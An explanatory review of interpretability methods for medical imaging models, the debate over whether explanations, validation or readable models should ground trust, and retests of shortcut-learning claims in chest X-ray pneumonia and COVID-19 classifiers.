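# The replication record of interpretability findings in clinical machine learning

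## What explanations of medical models claim, and how the claims are retested

Clinical machine learning fits statistical models to patient data, such as scans, skin photographs and hospital records, to predict a diagnosis or an outcome. The most accurate models are often neural networks, and inspecting one directly shows only millions of numbers. Researchers therefore often publish an explanation with the model. The explanation is the output of an interpretability method, and it states or shows in an image what a prediction depends on. This is an empirical claim that other researchers can check. The results matter to hospitals and to anyone weighing a frontier AI safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that cites interpretability findings.

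Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a network to read chest X-rays and overlaid several of the images with heat maps, which colour each region by its supposed influence on the prediction. One of the patients has a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it, and a chest tube to drain the air. A radiologist supplied the caption: "The model detects the abnormal lung to correctly predict the presence of pneumothorax." This is a claim about a computation inside the network rather than a description of the image. Because the chest contains both a collapsed lung and a tube, the heat map may not show which of them the network responded to.

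### How a classifier learns

A classifier of this kind takes in pixel values and puts out a probability for each disease. In between lie layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, the weights, and training sets them. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, which software had labelled with up to 14 diseases by processing the radiologists' written reports. The network handles 16 images at a time. A loss function turns the gap between the predicted probability and the label into a penalty, and an optimiser shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For pneumonia, the penalty on an image X with label y (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not) was

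$$L(X,y) = -w_+\, y \log p(Y{=}1|X) \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log p(Y{=}0|X)$$

where the factors w₊ and w₋ make up for the rarity of positive cases. The team held back 6,351 images for choosing the best version of the network and another 420 for testing it, with no patient in more than one set.

The usual test score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.768 for pneumonia.

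The training loss does not refer to lungs, so a model can learn any pattern that lowers it. Some of those patterns are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease and may fail elsewhere. A visible shortcut, such as a ruler or an ink mark, is called a spurious marker. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, always placing stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once they broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the position. Shape, position, or a count of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have worked equally well on the first test, and no score on similar data can distinguish between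 them. The score of 0.889 for pneumothorax has the same weakness, since the test images came from a random split of the same collection. Explanations are supposed to show which rule a model has learned.

### How the explanations are made

Gradient maps are the simplest kind. If a model's score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A network as a whole is not a weighted sum, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by one near a single image. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and drew its magnitude. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Such a map does not distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it, as Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial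 Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, computes a stack of feature maps, each a small grid recording where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by how strongly the class score responds to it and add the maps up:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad H^c_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k\, A^k_p\Big)$$

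Here yᶜ is the score for class c before its conversion to a probability, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, p runs over its Z grid positions, and H is the heat drawn at each position. Taking the maximum with 0 removes negative values, leaving only evidence for the class. CheXNet's maps came from CAM, an older method that Grad-CAM extends to networks of other designs. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. On one common network, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, stretched to cover the whole image, so a thin tube and the lung beside it can easily share a cell.

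Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it back through the network one layer at a time. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. They require the total to stay constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the technique to tissue slides, where red pixels count for the class and blue ones against it. Different maps can satisfy the constant-total requirement, including unrealistic ones. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves the total but assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction, which is seldom realistic.

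LIME needs no access to the network's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of them, and record the model's output each time. They then fit a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to altered images that stay close to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients form the explanation. For text the procedure removes words. Formally, LIME picks the explanation g that minimises

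$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly g mimics the model f near the case x, the function π setting what counts as near, and the second penalises complexity. If the model bends sharply even in that neighbourhood, no short formula will fit; the size of the misfit at least gives a warning.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Begin with the model's average prediction, reveal the patient's features one at a time, note how much each moves the prediction, and average over every possible order of revealing. For a set F of features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give feature i the value

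$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

with v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The values sum to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. Since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, practical versions approximate, and a common simplification treats the features as independent. Blood pressure, weight and age are not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still lists sensitivity to correlated features among the method's limits.

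Some networks, including most that process text, build each new layer by mixing information from all the words or image patches. Attention weights set how much each one contributes, and researchers can read them off without extra calculation. This convenience led many to regard attention as inherently interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this claim needs proof like any other. They hold readable models, those simple enough for a person to follow in full, to the same standard.

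Concept attribution explains a network's output using concepts that a clinician would recognise, rather than pixels. For example, it can test whether microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina, influence a network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. In the method described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the analyst runs images that show the concept and random images through the network, then finds the direction in its internal activity that separates the two sets. The concept's score, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of diseased images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the disease. Random images used in place of the concept also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard any concept whose scores do not differ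 reliably from 0.5.

### Three claims in one picture

Readers can take the pneumothorax heat map to support a claim about the model (its score depends on this region), the dataset (what appears here tends to accompany the label), or the disease (what appears here is a sign of pneumothorax). Suppose the network relied on the tube. The claims about the model and the dataset would then be true of the tube, but the claim about the disease would be false, because doctors insert the tube after they have made the diagnosis. The collapsed lung is a sign of the disease and also accompanies the label, but the caption's claim that the network used it would be false.

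Some pneumothorax classifiers appear to rely on the chest drains used to treat the condition. In the data behind *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most X-rays labelled pneumothorax contain a drain, and the classifier did far worse on the cases without one, the untreated patients for whom detection matters most. A classifier in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had an AUROC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without, and the paper quotes an earlier result of 0.94 against 0.77. Other models show a smaller difference. The one in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) performed about as well without tubes, while the models tested beside it lost between 5.3% and 8.8%. The newest measurement, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*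 (2026), is 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Models trained for the same task can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on drains, even when drains predict the label in the dataset. Even a wide gap is only indirect evidence that a particular model relies on them, because patients with drains may also have larger and more obvious collapses.

SHAP's definition has the same ambiguity, since someone must decide how to treat features whose values are not yet known. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. The version of SHAP that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit. The version that respects the correlations gave it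 some, although the model had never received it. Chen and colleagues consider both results correct, the first as an account of the model and the second as an account of the data. Using gene measurements and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they found that the version that respects correlations recovered more of the 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) extends this second approach by estimating importance from only the data and the predictions. Because it has no access to the model, it cannot give explanations that are true to the model.

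An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a medical expert. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert judgement can only measure plausibility, because an expert who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations would reflect what the model computes. A milder case appears in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020), where a radiologist reviewed the Grad-CAM maps and one map for a correctly detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) highlighted the wrong place. The paper still cites "precise identification of the disease regions" in support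 of clinical use. Because any summary of a network loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than require it to be perfectly faithful.

### Kinds of retest

Retests differ in what they change, and so in which claim they can overturn.

| Retest | What the tester does | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
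| Re-analysis | Analyses the original data or code afresh | What the dataset contains; any finding that rests on an error |
| Retraining check | Trains the same design with another random start or data split and compares the explanations | A claim about the data or the disease drawn from a single trained network |
| External validation | Tests the model on patients from another hospital or dataset | That the features the model learned mark the disease wherever it occurs |
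| Intervention test | Changes the suspected feature in the input, or a component in the model, and measures the output | What the model uses |
| Comparison with a second method | Explains the same prediction another way | That the explanation does not depend on the choice of method |

Retraining checks work because training involves chance. In *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation*, Renard, Guedria and colleagues (2020) trace the variation between training runs to random steps in the optimiser, the choice of training images, and arithmetic on graphics processors that does not always repeat exactly. They found one study that had trained networks several times on the same medical images. The networks differed, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. If two such networks give different heat maps, each map may be faithful to its own network,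 but the inference from either map to the disease fails.

External validation is imprecise in another way. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites a model that scored 0.87 on X-rays from the collection it was trained on and 0.74 on X-rays from a different one. Something the model had learned did not generalize to the second collection, but we can't tell what from the drop alone.

The most direct test of a claim about the model is an intervention. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes. To test the CheXNet caption this way, researchers would cover the tube, then the lung edge, and compare how far the output drops each time. However, a radiograph with a blank rectangle resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may react to the rectangle itself. Researchers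 can also intervene on the training set. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a training set built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain, which means the strength of the shortcut is known in advance. The drain labels for one of the paper's two datasets are somewhat noisy because they came largely from another classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images.

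Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with this kind of covering test on 2,510 everyday photographs. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both methods ordered the regions identically, was 0.254. That was higher than CAM's 0.208 and supported their statement that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but it is low agreement for two methods meant to measure the same thing. They also showed that a map can suggest a problem that other evidence then confirms. Grad-CAM suggested that a network sorting doctors from nurses was relying on faces and hair. A count of the training images showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The original network scored 82% at test time. After they rebalanced the images and retrained, the new network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

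### Reproduction, replication and verdicts

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction from replication. Reproduction means getting consistent results from the original data, code and methods. Replication means getting consistent results on the same question from new data, allowing for the uncertainty in the system under study. Generalisability is the extent to which a result applies to other populations or settings. A result caused by a fault in the dataset can be reproduced indefinitely, because every rerun uses the same data.

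Medical papers do not always distinguish replication from generalisability in the same way. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, call their work a replication of a study on Alzheimer's disease. They kept its analysis but used skin photographs instead of brain scans, which is closer to a test of generalisability under the National Academies' definitions. While preparing the photographs, they found 45 lesion identifiers that each belonged to more than one patient, and identical images filed as different lesions. The dataset's creators confirmed the mistakes.

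Five verdicts cover the outcomes:

- *Held up*: a retest that could have refuted the claim supported it.
- *Held in part*: the claim survived for some models, datasets or features and failed for others.
- *Contradicted*: a retest able to refute the claim produced evidence against it.
- *Not reproduced*: someone repeated the original analysis on the original data and could not obtain the reported result. The claim may still be true, but it has lost its support.
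- *Never retested*: there is no known published retest.

The CheXNet caption falls under the last of these. The drain studies compared scores between groups of patients, and no one seems to have published an experiment that covered the tube in that radiograph and reran the network.

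## Three views on what explanations are worth as evidence

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model like CheXNet usually has test scores and, often, a few heat maps whose captions nobody has retested. Researchers disagree about how much the maps should count as evidence beyond the scores. The philosopher Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares three ways of dealing with an opaque medical model: explain its outputs, rely on evidence that it performs well, or replace it with one that people can read. Each approach has committed defenders, who disagree partly about facts that retests can settle.

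### Explanations as an audit tool

Auditors of finished models have the most practical reason to want explanations, because a good test score can hide a shortcut. External validation exposes some shortcuts, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) argue in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that it can miss others. Suppose that more men than women have the disease at two hospitals. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at either one, so a model that learned to rely partly on sex at the first would also benefit from it at the second, and its external test score would look like skill at reading lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee conclude that developers should have to use explanations before a medical model reaches patients. In their audit of COVID-19 classifiers, they used heat maps to find suspicious features and then edited the images to test whether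 those features mattered.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers of skin lesions, two of them smartphone apps. For each photograph, a second network produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists then described the differences without knowing which version was which. The procedure is elaborate because simpler ones had a poor record; the researchers concede that efforts to apply explanation tools "often miss severe faults". Heat maps work especially poorly for skin photographs because several signs dermatologists look for, such as multiple colours and an irregular pigment network, can occupy the same spot. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that medical classifiers need vetting "by interrogating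 their reasoning processes".

In an audit of this kind, an explanation only has to suggest a fault that an experiment can then confirm. A false lead only wastes time, but a missed fault is more serious because an auditor who finds nothing may conclude that the model is sound.

Chanwoo Kim, Soham Gadgil and Su-In Lee restated the position for a wider audience in UW News' *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025). They use "transparency" to mean openness about data, training and testing as well as explanations. Gadgil thinks many developers have no incentive to look past benchmark scores, and wants regulation to create one. Kim goes further than the audits by asking clinicians to learn enough about explanation techniques to explain a model's predictions to their patients. But critics of explanations focus on the clinician's situation, which is one patient and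 one heat map, whereas auditors can study thousands of images and edit them at will.

### Validation in place of explanation

The best-known criticism is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but deny that explanations help with single predictions. They argue that a clinician must decide whether an explanation makes sense, too often has no sound basis for deciding, and falls back on intuition. For example, a doctor who recognises a kidney in the highlighted part of a heat map is likely to assume that the network responded to the kidney, and has no way to check. Cinà, Röber and colleagues set out this argument before answering it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025).

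The second step is that an account of how a model reached its output is not a reason to believe the output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) attributes this point to Ghassemi and colleagues and observes that it applies to every explanation, including a perfectly faithful one. If both steps are right, better heat maps would not solve the problem, and the evidence for trusting a prediction has to come from validation.

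Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that explanations can do harm. They object that rationalising an opaque model's output after the fact leaves users believing they understand the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations but cite two experiments that support this concern. In one, explanations with no content could produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In the other, explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's cue instead of looking for oneself. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*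 (2026), developers often use explanations to restore confidence in models that perform unevenly across hospitals and patient groups, but the explanations are themselves unstable.

The positive case for validation rests on how medicine treats drugs. Cinà and colleagues trace it to McCoy and colleagues, who argue in *Believing in black boxes* (2021) that machine learning can be evidence-based without being explainable. In medicine, for example, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still not certain why lithium steadies mood. Persuasive theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and trials eventually showed the theory to be false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development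 never win approval, although most began with a reasonable account of why they should work.

On this reasoning, an account of why a model should work deserves similar caution. Regulators would approve a model for a stated task after testing it on varied populations and against standard care, and would keep checking it once hospitals were using it. Accuracy also matters morally, because a hospital that picks a less accurate model that its staff find easier to follow will miss some diagnoses the other model would have made.

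Defenders of explanations accept much of this evidence but dispute what follows from it. Cinà and colleagues reply that the kidney problem mainly affects images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, the features are quantities such as glucose or body mass index. A doctor who learns that a model treated a worrying laboratory value as harmless has a specific reason to distrust the model, and can report the problem so that others look for a wider fault. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model. In the mortality example of Chen and colleagues, one version of SHAP assigned importance to body mass index, which the model had never received, so a doctor could understand the feature and still be misled about the model.

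Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between explanation and validation, since a developer can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, so it helps to discard an implausible model before the trial begins. They do not accept the comparison with drugs either. They consider a model closer to a radiography machine, because its reliability may drop when the input data change. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because the machines can fail in ways that an operator has to understand.

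Hatherley and colleagues argue instead that an unfaithful explanation could still help a user predict how a model will respond to a changed input, or help a clinician decide when to overrule it. They note that people rely on human experts' reasons, even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system came with heat maps. To counter overconfidence, they suggest measures such as requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

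Defending explanations on the grounds that they make clinicians more accurate concedes a good deal to the critics, because the evidence for that benefit is a trial with clinicians, which is the standard the critics wanted all along. An explanation that passes such a trial is useful, but it is not necessarily evidence about what the model computes. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) doubt that either explanations or accuracy figures settle the worries of the professionals who use these systems. They propose adding institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias, and how they worked with the clinicians who would use it.

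### Readable models instead of explained ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are carefully prepared and come as a table of meaningful features, such as age or a test result. Auditors and critics both tend to assume instead that the most accurate model will be opaque. Rudin draws on work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Cinà and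 colleagues give a medical example, a stroke model Rudin helped develop, which matched the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score.

Finding such a model is an optimisation problem. From a family F of candidates, such as all short decision trees, the algorithm chooses the model f that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f \text{ misclassifies case } i\big] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

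The first term is the error rate on n training cases, and the second penalises length. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more effort and expert knowledge to build.

Rudin's first argument against explaining opaque models is that any explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Agreement on predictions is also not enough, because an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS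 of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have used race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history in the data.

Heat maps also fail to show what the network does with the region they highlight. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this, and a reader may then trust both the map and a network that could be wrong every time.

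Rudin bases the case for accurate, readable models on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Because data are finite, this set may contain many different models, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. Rudin offers this as a conjecture, supported by the observation that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy. If many models do fit the data almost equally well, the features in a readable model may be one selection among many that would work equally well. They are therefore weak evidence about the disease, as is a heat map from a single trained network.

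Images are the hardest case for this view, and most heat-map claims concern them. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision, and proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up weighted similarities to reach its answer. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. Unlike a heat map, the comparison is part of the computation that produces the answer. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and the layers that do so are no easier to interpret than those in the original networks.

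Another objection is that a person can read a model and still misunderstand it. Caruana and colleagues (2015) reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowers their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma. Defenders of validation answer that the network was right about who dies under ordinary care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. Showing doctors the association could even encourage that mistake if they read it as causal. Supporters of readable models can reply that accuracy alone does not help patients, and that a slightly less accurate model may do more good if clinicians know when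 to act on it.

Rudin wants regulators to bar opaque models from some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither proposal would forbid a network that clearly outperformed every interpretable alternative.

### Where the views part

The positions overlap more than a reader would expect from the titles. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations of a model's general behaviour. Rudin concedes that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed that a chest X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" on the films. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, still tell developers to prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible. The remaining disagreements concern five questions.

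- *Were the reported shortcuts real?* The case for audits depends on explanations having found faults that later experiments confirmed. If editing a suspected marker leaves the output unchanged, the explanation raised a false alarm.
- *Do explanations track the model?* Rudin's argument shows that they must fail somewhere, but not how often or how badly. Auditors can tolerate some failures. A clinician relying on one map for one patient has much less room for them.
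- *Is plausibility evidence?* Ghassemi and colleagues regard a clinician's sense that an explanation looks right as unwarranted intuition. Cinà and colleagues think that sense can be informative when the features have clear meanings. If experts also approve explanations that researchers know to be unfaithful, their approval supports very little.
- *Do readable models escape the problem?* They are faithful by construction, which settles the claim about the model and leaves open the claims about the dataset and the disease. A short rule can contain a shortcut as easily as a network can. One test case is a small decision tree for COVID-19 patients built on blood tests.
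- *Do explanations catch errors?* Hatherley and colleagues cite a gain in accuracy, and the critics cite experiments in which explanations made people more credulous. Auditors face a harder version of the question, which is whether an explanation can reveal a fault that nobody already suspected.

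## Chest X-rays: did models rely on hospital markers?

Much of the case for using explanations to audit medical models comes from two studies of chest X-rays. In both, heat maps highlighted the small markers, often metal tokens, that technicians place in a corner of the image to show the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different markers, so a marker can reveal where an X-ray comes from. If a disease is more common at one hospital than another, knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis.

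### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks modelled on CheXNet. They used the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) X-rays that had been used for CheXNet, along with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept another 3,807, from Indiana University's network, for testing the pneumonia models. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUROCs.

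| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of their images, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The mixture is easier because knowing which hospital an image came from helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, where that knowledge doesn't help, the network scored 0.815. This was still the best result of the three networks, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the differences are uncertain. So 0.931 overstated how well the network recognized pneumonia, but it was no worse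 at this than the other two networks.

To test whether the networks exploited differences between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The claim that pneumonia networks exploit differences between hospitals *held up* in this experiment, which changed the training data directly and did not use heat maps.

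Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia network, to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Heat maps meant to show how it told the hospitals apart highlighted the image corners and the metal tokens, but the researchers published no such maps for the pneumonia network. The tokens stood out in individual images only after the researchers had subtracted the average heat. Other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The maps divided each X-ray into 49 cells, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering a token would probably have left the hospital easy to recognise.

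Later accounts often simplify these results. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, says the models predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-rays came from. That cannot fully explain the predictions, because the network trained on both hospitals still scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, which uses the study as a lesson for AI alignment, reports that the models did far better at their own hospitals. The study found a statistically significant difference in only three of five comparisons. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that retests whether the tokens influenced the pneumonia network's predictions by covering them and rerunning the network.

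Zech and colleagues also trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with inverted greys and carried distinctive text, including a label for portable scanners. Rudin thought an explanation would have exposed a network that was picking up the word "portable". But the researchers noticed the text and the inverted greys only when they looked through the images.

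### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate these classifiers, called this "worst-case confounding" in an account published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

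To recreate the situation, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with negatives from the NIH collection. A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

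The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only those whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. External validation therefore gave good evidence that the networks had learned something specific to each dataset, but it could not identify what they had learned.

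Heat maps pointed to features the classifiers might rely on. They often highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, arrows left over from published figures, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then trained two image generators, one to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators altered the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, as well as the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually changed their answer when shown the altered image, but because the generators changed several features at once, the experiment could not show how much any one of them mattered.

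To isolate the markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. The claims that these networks used markers and the patient's position both *held up*. The marker swap is also the closest thing to a retest of Zech and colleagues' claim about tokens, though with a different disease and different networks.

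Heat maps helped reveal the markers, but DeGrave and colleagues also found them without using a network. They averaged all the images in each collection, and the differences in markers and borders were visible in the averages. Averaging shows which shortcuts are available in the data, but a heat map is needed to suggest which ones a network used, and an edited image can confirm it. Janizek told the Allen School that the networks could seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only became clear over many images. A hospital that checks only a few heat maps before buying a model could therefore miss these problems.

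DeGrave and colleagues went further and concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the remainder could come from shortcuts that work everywhere, such as the patient's sex. Networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals, and the difference in patient position appears in both datasets. But DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much these features contributed to the score at new hospitals, and their estimate was never retested. It also concerns networks they trained themselves, modelled on published ones. The Allen School reported that at least one published system, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients.

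### Hiding the lungs

If a network can still make a diagnosis when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) used this approach to test whether a network could identify where an image came from. Maguolo and Nanni took X-rays from four collections, including the main public source of COVID-19 images, and blacked out a large square in the middle of each image. A small network trained to identify the collection from what was left had an AUROC between about 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections.

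They also trained networks to recognise COVID-19 images while holding back one of the other collections for testing. The AUROC was 0.68 and 0.62 on the two large American collections, and about 0.4 on a collection of children's X-rays, which looked unlike any of the training images. This matches the loss that DeGrave and colleagues found at new hospitals. The two experiments show that the reported scores would have been possible without using any signs of COVID-19. They don't show that a particular published classifier ignored the lungs, since a network may use both the lungs and the border when both are visible.

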